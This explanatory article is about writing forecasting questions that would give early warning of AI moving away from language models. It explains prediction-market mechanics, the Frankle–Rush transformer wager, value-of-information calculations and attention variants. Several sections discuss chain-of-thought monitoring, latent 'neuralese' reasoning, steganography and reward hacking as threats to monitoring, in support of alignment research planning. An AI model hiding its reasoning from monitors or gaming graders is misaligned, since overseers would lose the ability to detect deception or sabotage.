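# Writing forecasting questions that detect a shift away from language-model-based AI

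## How forecasting questions work, and what a shift away from language models would mean

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with a deadline and agreed rules for deciding the answer. Websites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket host thousands of them, on elections, wars, diseases and technology. Each site combines its users' forecasts or bets into a probability that moves as people change their minds. A small number of these questions are about the design of AI systems, for example whether the best systems in a given year will still be language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) or whether they will still use the same type of neural network.

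The answers matter to people who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. For example, a research group might build software that scans the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of deception or sabotage. The software is useful as long as the leading models reason in readable words. If the industry moves to systems that don't, several years of the group's work may no longer apply, so the group would want to know while it can still hire different people or start a second project. A forecasting question could give that warning with little effort, but if the question is badly written, its forecast could stay at 95% throughout the change.

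Some people in the field already worry about a near-term shift away from language models. The forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* points to research on networks that adjust themselves with each input as they process a text, and lists related techniques such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and test-time training. Some of these techniques are added to existing models and others replace them, so even someone who shares the worry would have trouble dating the shift.

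### What is inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, describes such a model as a stack of repeated layers, each of which refines the representation of every token.

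The layers need some way to move information between tokens, since the meaning of "it" depends on an earlier noun. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network in which an operation named attention does this job. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j that comes before it (and with its own), and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

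a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. Token i then receives the average of the values v_j, weighted by the shares a_ij. Every token thus has direct access to every earlier one, however far back. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

Recurrent networks, an older design, read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. This takes little compute on long texts, but the summary loses detail. State-space layers and linear attention are newer designs that also keep a fixed-size summary, and they run far better on modern chips than the old recurrent networks did. A hybrid model mixes these layers with standard attention. When Ai2 compared its Olmo Hybrid model with transformers token by token, the hybrid did better on nouns, verbs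 and adjectives, and on words such as pronouns that depend on following what is going on. Its lead almost disappeared on phrases that repeat earlier text word for word, where attention can retrieve the answer directly.

Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a math problem or a programming job, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, but it can also work without pre-training. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games.

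Much recent reinforcement learning on language models rewards a correct final answer after a long stretch of written reasoning, called the chain of thought. Because the chain of thought is ordinary text, people and programs can monitor it. A model could instead carry its intermediate steps forward as internal numbers, without turning them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning or "neuralese".

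The phrase "a shift away from language models" is therefore ambiguous. A company could replace every attention layer with something else while its models still wrote out their reasoning in English, and this would barely affect the monitoring group from the example. If a company instead kept the 2017 transformer but its models stopped writing out their reasoning, the group's project would fail, even though a question asking whether the models are still transformers would resolve Yes.

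### The parts of a question

A forecasting question has a short title, which people see in lists, and longer resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding between Yes and No. The criteria often name a source, such as a leaderboard or an official statistic, on which the decision will rest. Forecasting and trading end at the closing date. At resolution, a person or body called the resolver announces the answer. On Metaculus, staff and moderators resolve questions. On Manifold, the market's creator normally does. Polymarket relies on an outside system in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it, and holders of a crypto token vote on the disputes.

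When a question's title and criteria conflict, careful traders follow the criteria. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as the everyday hazard of prediction markets, where people make money from criteria that do not match the common-sense meaning of the question. Question writers can guard against this by leaving room for judgment. Leo Gao created Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art). Gao promised to decide personally if the published evaluations were ambiguous but one model was obviously better, and to resolve Yes if it was too close to call. Matthew Barnett went further in Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which leaves the choice of model to Barnett's "sole judgement".

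### Where the probability comes from

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than place bets. After a question resolves, the site scores their forecasts with a rule that gives them the best expected score if they report what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, the headline number, called the Community Prediction, is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 16 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 20 times the weight of the oldest (e⁴ divided by e¹).

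Manifold uses play money called mana. A Yes share pays one mana if the answer is Yes, and a No share pays one mana otherwise. A program called an automated market maker holds a pool of both kinds of share and takes the other side of most trades. In the simplest version, the pool holds y Yes shares and n No shares, the displayed probability is n / (y + n), and every trade must leave y × n unchanged.

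Suppose the pool holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares, so the probability is 50%, and a trader spends 50 mana on Yes. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares, adds them to the pool, and then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 10,000. The pool then has 150 No shares and about 67 Yes shares. The trader receives about 83 Yes shares, and the probability rises to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each, the same 50 mana would have raised the probability only to 52%.

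Polymarket traders use real money and mostly trade with one another through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A winning share pays one dollar. If one person offers 64 cents for Yes and another offers 36 cents for No, together they put up the dollar that backs one pair of shares. The probability Polymarket displays is normally the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 11 cents on every Yes share bought at 64 cents, so they have reason to keep buying until the price reaches about 75 cents or they run out of money.

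Some of the forecasters and traders are now programs. By July 2026, according to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the best bots and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. The founder of one startup said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another real-money exchange. The essay expresses much less confidence about long-range and strange questions, on which neither bots nor humans have much of a track record. Questions about a change in the basic design of AI probably belong in that category.

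### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known question of this type began as a bet between two computer scientists in 2022. They bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art on "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, on January 1, 2027. Jonathan Frankle, a professor at Harvard who also worked at the AI company MosaicML, took Yes, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took No. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

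Rush gave the background in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. A state-space model named S4 was doing well on various tasks at the time, and Rush wanted to see whether it, or another design very different from the transformer, could become dominant. Rush had also been preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important had. Code from 2017 was still roughly right, and Rush wondered whether that would be true after another five years.

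Rush was already pessimistic, saying "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Rush argued that developers are conservative because training a very large model takes years of planning, and that the transformer's rivals have an even harder time once chip makers build hardware around it. These reasons have little to do with whether a better design exists, and Rush described the bet as being partly about "the sociology of science". In the abstract of a 2023 MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, Rush called the bet an "off-hand wager" but considered the question it raised, whether attention is central to the success of these models, to be open.

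On the podcast Latent Space in May 2023, Frankle argued that fundamental improvements in architecture are rare, pointing out that convolutional networks, an older design for images, were still in use and that recurrent networks had lasted for decades. Frankle also said, "I can't wait to collect from Sasha on that bet." A MosaicML colleague on the same program said that a lot would depend on what counts as attention.

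The wager omits or underspecifies several of the usual parts of a forecasting question. It has a catchy title and an exact date, but its one-sentence criteria don't specify which benchmarks count or how much a network can change before it is no longer "Transformer-like". The sentence also names no leaderboard or other source. The two bettors will apparently have to resolve the question by agreeing between themselves. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count, Rush was unsure about one built mostly from transformer blocks and said he would have to talk with Frankle to decide. These gaps are fine in a friendly bet between colleagues who trust each other, but they become flaws when strangers trade on the outcome or a research group wants to plan around it.

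The Metaculus users will_aldred and elifland turned the bet into a more formal question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024). It opened on May 14, 2024, closes on December 31, 2026, and is due to resolve on January 2, 2027. A 2025 copy of the page includes background notes that describe PaLM (2022) and Megatron NLG 530B (2021) as "currently" in the lead. Such background goes out of date, so forecasters should give it far less weight than the resolution criteria.

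As of early December 2026, the wager is unsettled, and its terms don't allow it to be settled before January 1. The public forecasts differ widely. Manifold was at 64% in a copy from April 2026, and Metaculus was at 98% in a copy from November 2025.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The leading AI systems are still language models, and most AI investment goes to them. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes investors committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

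The alternatives are small by that measure, but they are well beyond academic side projects. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His startup, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in an environment, including the results of their own actions. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Louis Castricato's Overworld also work on world models. Castricato quit Brown University after studying language models for more than seven years. He told O'Brien that fundamental research on them was basically over and that what remained was "just applications."

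David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, is pursuing reinforcement learning at his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer. Valuations and funding rounds are weak evidence about which technology will win, because founders have good reason to present their work as a break with the past and investors can profit even if most of their investments fail. Still, this evidence makes it hard to defend a near-zero probability of a shift away from language models.

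Some researchers at the large laboratories also consider a paradigm shift a realistic possibility. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Genewein (2026) describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents and recursive self-improvement. The essay concerns a later stage than most forecasting questions cover.

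Meanwhile, the architecture of language models is changing. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) surveys hybrids of up to 397 billion parameters (weights). In Qwen3.5, three layers of linear attention precede each layer of full attention. The 56-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H has 54 state-space layers and only 10 attention layers. Kimi K3 is larger, at 2.78 trillion parameters, and according to the newsletter writer erogol, 69 of its 93 attention layers are linear. These hybrids are still language models and write text like the others, but standard attention does a minority of the mixing between tokens. It is less clear whether they are "Transformer-like". By August 2025, a trader on Manifold had asked how the wager would treat hybrids such as Jamba, an earlier model of this kind. The wager's one-sentence proposition does not settle the question.

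## Choosing the question whose answer would change research plans

Before writing a question, researchers need to work out which fact about future AI systems their own plans depend on. That fact is the subject of their target question. The outcome of the Frankle–Rush wager could depend on whether a hybrid such as Kimi K3 is "Transformer-like", but few alignment projects depend on that. The answer would hardly matter to the monitoring group, though a group that studies attention itself might have to start again. If the target question can't be settled for years, researchers also need indicator questions, which resolve sooner and whose answers should change the probability of the target.

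At least one research agenda explicitly depends on AI remaining based on language models. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what it would take to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on a program that reads the system's chain of thought. Its conclusion includes the condition that the leading AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought", which no single research group controls. The paper links to prediction markets on its assumptions and invites other researchers to take part.

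### Four changes that a shift can mean

A change of architecture replaces parts of the network, for example attention layers with state-space layers, which hurts research on those parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the components of a trained network compute, includes a lot of work on attention, and much of it would not apply to a network without attention layers. Something similar may have happened when the field moved from convolutional networks to transformers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked AI experts for warning signs of catastrophe, and one expert named a lack of progress on interpretability, in which researchers in 2040 might still not understand transformers as well as they understood convolutional networks when the study was done. Research that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs would lose little. For example,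 a test of whether a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack works the same way whatever layers the model uses.

If models stopped writing their intermediate reasoning steps in readable words, programs that monitor the chain of thought would have nothing to read, and there would be less reason to study steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models with latent reasoning might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Methods that read a model's internal numbers directly would still be useful, and probably more useful than now. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes one such method from Anthropic, which translates internal states into readable explanations. These explanations can contain false claims, so the method cannot yet replace a written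 chain of thought.

Developers could change the training method by putting most of their computing power into reinforcement learning, or by skipping human text altogether, as AlphaZero skipped human games. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of today's reasoning to pre-training, in which models learn to use words roughly as people do. Research that relies on this would become less useful if pre-training shrank or disappeared. Work on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly, would matter more.

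The source of new capabilities is whatever makes this year's best system better than last year's. It can change even when the training method for the main model does not. For example, a company could keep the same text-trained model at the center of its product for two years, while nearly all the improvement came from search programs around the model or from weights that kept changing after release. Forecasts based on the size of pre-training runs would then be wrong. Safety tests that the company ran only before release would miss abilities that appeared later. Interpretability work on the central model would still apply if its weights stayed fixed.

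### Why one change can happen without the others

Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 have a different architecture but still write readable text, and there is a structural reason to expect this to continue. Korbak and colleagues point out that information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If an early layer needs an intermediate result from a late layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A sufficiently long chain of steps must therefore pass through the written text. Linear attention and state-space layers add a hidden channel, because each layer passes a summary from one token to the next. But the summary stays at the same level of the network, so it gives the last layer no route back to the first. Korbak and colleagues make their argument only for transformers, but it should therefore hold for hybrids too, with some allowance for any computation done within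 the summaries.

The opposite case is an ordinary transformer that reasons latently. A developer can feed the last layer's output straight back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word at every step, and train the model to use it. Every layer would still be a standard attention layer. The terminology can obscure this, since Korbak and colleagues discuss latent reasoning under the heading "Novel architectures".

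Models can also keep reasoning in text that people no longer understand. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward legible reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that language models trained this way can drift away from readable English. A question about whether models "reason in text" might still resolve Yes after such a drift. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much hidden step-by-step computation a model can do. The measure is meant to track worrying architectural changes. It leaves out how much reinforcement learning makes written reasoning uninterpretable, because that line is harder to define.

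A question about transformers could give the monitoring group a false alarm as easily as it could fail to warn them of a real change. The group should ask directly about readable reasoning, even though that is harder to define than a transformer.

### Roger's argument for asking about text

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued that the medium in which AIs reason should affect researchers' priorities. Roger wants to know whether the first AIs that greatly accelerate AI research will store their intermediate thoughts and memories mainly as text. Roger also posted the question on the prediction market Manifold, with a technical definition based on the number of computing steps between readable words.

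Roger's most direct reason is that some research, such as work on steganography and chain of thought, is specific to text. Some plans for making AI safe also depend on text, because monitoring an AI's thoughts is much more likely to succeed if they are in words. The remaining reason applies to people who don't work on text. Studies of how networks organize their internal numbers, or of which solutions a training procedure tends to favor, are more useful when done on the kind of AI that ends up mattering. If that AI won't think mainly in text, these researchers should look for results that transfer across architectures and types of data. The answer could therefore change how they design experiments as well as which projects they choose.

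In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger combines three claims: the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core; a single pass through such a model is too short to work out a plan for defeating humanity; and the models will solve complex tasks by writing in English. Roger put the probability that all three are true at about 20%, assuming such systems arrive before 2030.

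The case for English is that training on human text helps a model that writes out its steps, because its notes resemble that text. A model with a private internal language would have to build it from scratch with very little feedback, since the language would only become useful after thousands of steps. Roger's main doubt was that reinforcement learning might develop such a language anyway, given enough computing power. The 20% estimate is also old, from a time when Roger had seen no convincing case of a language model doing well on tasks that take an experienced person more than a minute of continuous thought.

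Even at 20%, Roger recommended more work on steganography and on supervising text, because few people were working on these problems and AIs that think in text are not safe by default. A project can be worth doing even when its central assumption is probably false, so a group has to consider both the probability of a shift and how much each project would achieve with and without one.

### How much an answer would tell

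Value of information measures how much the answer to an indicator question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the target. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p1) − (1 − q)·H(p0)

Here p is the current probability that the target question resolves Yes, and q is the probability that the indicator resolves Yes. After a Yes on the indicator, the probability of the target becomes p1; after a No, it becomes p0. The function H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

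H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is one bit when x is 50%, as for a coin toss, and falls to zero as x approaches 0% or 100%. The four probabilities also have to fit together. The average of p1 and p0, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal p:

p = q·p1 + (1 − q)·p0

A forecaster who has chosen p, q and p1 has therefore already fixed p0.

Suppose that a monitoring group's target question is whether the leading AI systems will have stopped reasoning mainly in readable text by the end of 2030, and that the group puts the probability at 40% (p = 0.40). Indicator A is whether a large laboratory will release a flagship model with some latent reasoning within a year. The group gives this a 20% chance (q = 0.20) and would raise its probability for the target to 70% if it happened (p1 = 0.70). It follows that p0 is (0.40 − 0.20 × 0.70) / 0.80, or 0.325. The value of information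 is

0.971 − 0.20 × 0.881 − 0.80 × 0.910 ≈ 0.067 bits

Indicator B is a more dramatic event, in which all the large laboratories announce within a year that they are giving up written reasoning. This would raise the group's probability of the target to 90%, but the group gives it only a 2% chance. If it doesn't happen, the probability of the target falls from 40% to 39%. Indicator B provides about 0.016 bits of information on average, a quarter as much as A.

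The reason is that A accounts for much more of the target's probability than B does. The group gives a 14% chance that A happens and the target then resolves Yes (0.20 × 0.70), about a third of the target's total 40%. For B the figure is 1.8%. A rare event can be very informative if most of the target's probability comes from cases where that event happens.

The forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, includes code for this calculation and some practical advice. An indicator should not share resolution criteria with the target, because it would then score highly just for repeating part of the target question. Thinking about an indicator can also change p. In the post's example, a forecaster starts at 10% for the target, estimates the other three numbers, and finds that they imply 13%. The code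 labels its result as bits but takes logarithms to base 10, so the result has to be multiplied by 3.32 to convert it to bits.

### When an answer would change a decision

An answer can be informative without changing what a group does. Suppose the group must choose between two research agendas. Agenda X, on monitoring written reasoning, yields 10 units of useful results if text reasoning persists and none otherwise. Agenda Y, on methods that work for any kind of AI, yields 4 either way. With a 60% chance that text reasoning persists, X has an expected yield of 6, so the group chooses X.

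If the group can wait for indicator A before choosing, its choice will depend on the answer. After a Yes, the chance that text persists is only 30%, so X's expected payoff falls to 3 and the group switches to Y, whose payoff is 4. After a No, the group stays with X, whose expected payoff is now 6.75. The group's overall expected payoff is 0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 6.75 = 6.20, so the answer to A is worth 0.20 units. A Yes on indicator B would lower X's expected payoff to 1, so the group would gain 3 units by switching to Y. But a Yes on B has only a 2% chance, so B is worth 0.06 units. For comparison, knowing for certain whether text will persist would raise the group's expected payoff by 1.6 units.

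The group switches when the probability of a shift passes 60%, because at that point X is also worth 4 on average. An answer that leaves the probability on the same side of this threshold doesn't change its choice. For example, an indicator C might be equally likely to resolve Yes or No, and move the probability of a shift to 55% or 25%. Its value of information would be slightly higher than A's, but the group would choose X after either answer.

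| Indicator | q | p1 | p0 | Information (bits) | Gain in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.390 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0 |

Another group might have a better alternative to X. If Y were worth 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be 50%, and C would be worth 0.25. A public question can therefore be useful to only some readers, and a score in bits is a reasonable guide when the writer doesn't know who will use the answer. A group that writes questions for itself should first write down what it would do after a Yes and after a No, and choose a different question if the two plans are the same.

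The ranking of A and B can reverse once the losses from switching are included. Suppose hiring new people and abandoning half-finished work would lose the group 0.9 units. After a Yes on A, Y is only 1 unit better than X, so switching would gain just 0.1 units, which makes A worth 0.02. Switching after a Yes on B would still gain 2.1 units, which makes B worth about 0.04. A group that finds it very hard to change course is therefore better off asking about the rare, dramatic event. All these figures also assume that the answer arrives before the group has committed itself, since a late answer is worth less.

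### Getting indicators from experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding informative indicators. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by some earlier date and would raise their estimate a lot. They usually did this for two or three dates in a row, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. This produced a chain of events with an updated probability at each step, called a conditional tree.

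A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions and wrote the resolution criteria, but never finished the criteria for some of them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and later spent around 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their own questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

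Their score is the value of information divided by H(p), which gives the share of the uncertainty about the target that the answer would remove. The invented indicators A and B would score 6.9% and 1.7%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the platform questions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. Among questions resolving later, they scored eleven times as high, but chance could explain the difference. Popular questions about whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI would generate a full-length film scored 0.00%.

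The comparison was somewhat one-sided, as noted in the study, because platforms don't choose their questions for what they reveal about extinction. The ratings were also unstable. Only seven or eight people rated each question, and one of them accounted for most of the 3.55% average of the best-scoring question for 2030, which was about AI systems shutting many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or travel. That rater's score was 25%, and without it the average would be about 0.5%. The rater gave the event only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so this one rare event accounted for half of the rater's total estimate of the risk. In the one-minute round, the same rater's score had been 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the quick and careful scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The study is therefore decent evidence that searching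 deliberately for indicators finds better ones than picking popular questions does, but it is poor evidence about which indicator is best.

Some of the experts also rated questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why these experts thought a warning shot, meaning a harmful AI incident short of catastrophe, would make extinction more likely. In a comment, the institute warned that only four to six experts had forecast each question. An incident could show that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. Indicators of a shift in AI design have the same problem. If a laboratory released a model with latent reasoning, rivals might copy it, or they might promise to keep their own models readable. Forecasters should decide which effect they expect to be stronger before giving a value for p1.

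Of the 75 questions, two concern AI paradigms, and none is about the replacement of transformers or a move to latent reasoning. One expert suggested that leading systems might come to rely on reinforcement learning with long delays before any feedback. Under the team's criteria, this counts if it is true of the best language model on a certain benchmark, or if a panel of experts finds it true of at least three of the five most significant new AI systems. Another expert suggested that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might stop making progress. That question can resolve Yes if forecasting platforms, prediction markets and surveys of experts all agree that deep learning is no longer promising. Neither question reached the longer round of ratings.

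Of the questions that were carefully rated, the closest to a paradigm question came from Metaculus. It is about whether emulating a human brain on a computer will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. It scored low for information about extinction, at 0.23%, but might score much higher for information about a different outcome.

Researchers who want indicators of a shift will therefore find the study's method more useful than its questions. They could interview people whose projects depend on readable reasoning and ask what might happen in the next two years that would make them stop. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, since the full process took so much labor. They also regretted not asking interviewees how likely each event was, which is needed to calculate the value of information. Their interviewees tended to propose dramatic,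 improbable events over likelier, duller ones, so an interviewer may have to push for the likelier kind.

### Getting indicators from language models

AI systems could make this search take much less work. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a tournament its team ran at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, in which half the room wrote indicator questions and the other half judged them. The judges also saw questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which ones these were, and on average rated them as more informative than the human-written ones. The post describes the tournament as very small.

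Dai and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with market prices in place of human judges. They took 293 resolved questions from Polymarket as targets and gave eight language models up to ten news articles about each. Each model then had to write one indicator question per target that would resolve within a given 30-day window. Another AI system worked out from news reports when and how each indicator resolved. The score depends on how far the price of the target moved, comparing the average over the 24 hours before that moment (p) with the average over the 24 hours after it (p′):

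p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This formula requires only the answer that occurred, whereas the earlier one requires a probability for both answers. The two formulas agree when this one's scores are averaged over both answers, weighted by their probabilities. For the invented indicator A, the score would be 0.265 bits after a Yes and 0.017 after a No, and weighting these by 20% and 80% gives the same 0.067 as before. But a single score mostly reflects which answer came up, so Dai and colleagues report only averages for each model.

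Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. An indicator that resolved at a random hour would have scored 0.007 on average, and the other five models did not reliably beat that. Picking the hour with the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129, but no forecaster could realistically match this because some large movements are noise or complete surprises. The best models scored about twice as high as random timing but far below the hindsight score. Newer models may do better, because scores rose closely with general capability. Dai and colleagues could not test the latest models because their training data might have included the outcomes.

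The targets were actively traded questions on which prices moved within weeks. Prices on questions about the design of AI systems move more slowly, and those questions attract fewer traders, so the results may not carry over to them. A price can also move for reasons unrelated to the indicator. Partly to check for this, Dai and colleagues gave the resolved indicators to other language models and measured whether those models' forecasts of the targets improved. Indicators from Claude Opus 4.6 helped the most, while GPT-5.4's helped much less, even though its score was nearly as high. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring indicators concerned public announcements or statements of intent, which moved the market without providing much evidence about the final outcome. The same problem could affect questions about AI paradigms, because startups often announce that they are moving beyond language models.

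Small differences in wording had large effects. One target was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31. Claude Opus 4.6's indicator was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's required that a suspect be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on October 25, the price moved sharply, and the first indicator scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, and the second indicator scored 0.002 bits. Someone who wants early notice of latent reasoning has a similar choice between asking whether a leading laboratory will release a model that reasons latently and asking whether outside researchers will confirm that it has done so. Most forecasters would probably have changed their minds before the confirmation.

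## Defining "transformer" so that a new model can be classified

A group that studies attention does need a question about architecture, and that question needs a definition of "transformer" that will still work on models nobody has built yet. Question writers on Manifold have tried several definitions. Under all of them, the 2017 network is a transformer and a network with only old-fashioned recurrent layers is not. Many recent designs fall between these extremes, and the definitions classify them differently. Knowing which part of the network each design changes helps explain why.

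### Designs that leave attention alone

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts leaves attention unchanged but replaces the one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. In Kimi K3 it picks 16 of 896, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The model therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights on any one token, which saves a lot of computing power.

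A trader on the Frankle–Rush wager asked about mixture-of-experts models, and another replied on Manifold that Rush would accept them as long as each expert is a transformer. Taken literally, this would exclude Kimi K3, whose experts are feed-forward networks with no attention of their own. Rush presumably meant to accept such models.

A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blank or random tokens and fills in many positions at once, over several passes, rather than writing one token at a time. Each pass can use any kind of layer. LLaDA, a diffusion language model from 2025, uses standard transformer layers, except that each position can also attend to later ones. *Chimera* (2026) describes a diffusion image generator with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. A diffusion model can therefore also be a transformer or a hybrid.

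### Sparse attention and linear attention

Sparse attention needs less computation than full attention because it compares each token only with the earlier ones most likely to matter. In DeepSeek's design, a small extra network, the indexer, quickly scores each earlier position and selects the best, and the layer then runs ordinary attention on those. Moonshot adopted this design for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each token, and that the positions it leaves out remain available at the next step. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes a variant that averages the keys in each short block of tokens and scores whole blocks. On a text of a million tokens, this variant makes the attention calculation 7.6 times faster while the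 model processes its prompt.

Linear attention changes the formula itself. In standard attention, the output for token i is

y_i = Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d) v_j / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

where both sums run over all tokens j up to and including i. The exponential cannot be split into one finite part that depends on the query and another that depends on the key. The network therefore has to keep every key and value, in case a later query needs them. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, estimates that a model with 70 billion weights would need about 320 gigabytes just to store them for a text of a million tokens.

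The simplest form of linear attention drops the exponential and the division:

y_i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j

Now the query can come out of the sum. The network can add up the keys and values in advance, in a table S, and apply each query to the total:

S_i = S_{i−1} + k_i v_iᵀ

y_i = S_iᵀ q_i

The term k_i v_iᵀ is a grid containing the product of each number in the key and each number in the value. The grid is the same size for every token, so S never grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, gives the size of S in Qwen3.5 as 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers. A standard attention head with keys and values of length 128 would store 256 numbers per token, reaching 16,384 after 64 tokens and 256 million after a million tokens.

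The drawback is that everything goes into the same table. If two tokens have the same key and their values are 3 and 5, a query that matches the key gets back 8. Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in Qwen3.5, reduces this problem by looking up what the table already holds for a key before writing to it:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, α_t controls how quickly old contents fade, and β_t controls how strongly the new value replaces the old one. When both are close to 1, the query in the example returns roughly 5. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention in Kimi K3, works much the same way but lets different parts of the table fade at different speeds.

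### Why there is no sharp line

State-space layers come from a different research tradition, the mathematics of control systems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, describe a calculation that can be written as

m_t = F_t m_{t−1} + W_t x_t

y_t = R_t m_t

where x_t is the input, m_t is a fixed-size memory, and F_t, W_t and R_t control how the layer forgets, writes and reads. Suppose that F_t is a single number α_t. If W_t is then treated as a key, x_t as a value and R_t as a query, this is linear attention with fading. The output is a weighted sum of the earlier values, in which token j gets the weight

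(α_{j+1} × … × α_t)(q_t · k_j)

Standard attention also produces a weighted sum of the earlier values, but it calculates the weights with an exponential instead of this layer's product and fading factor. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Dao and Gu that puts state-space layers and linear attention in one mathematical family. They add that standard attention is related to this family but not identical to any member of it.

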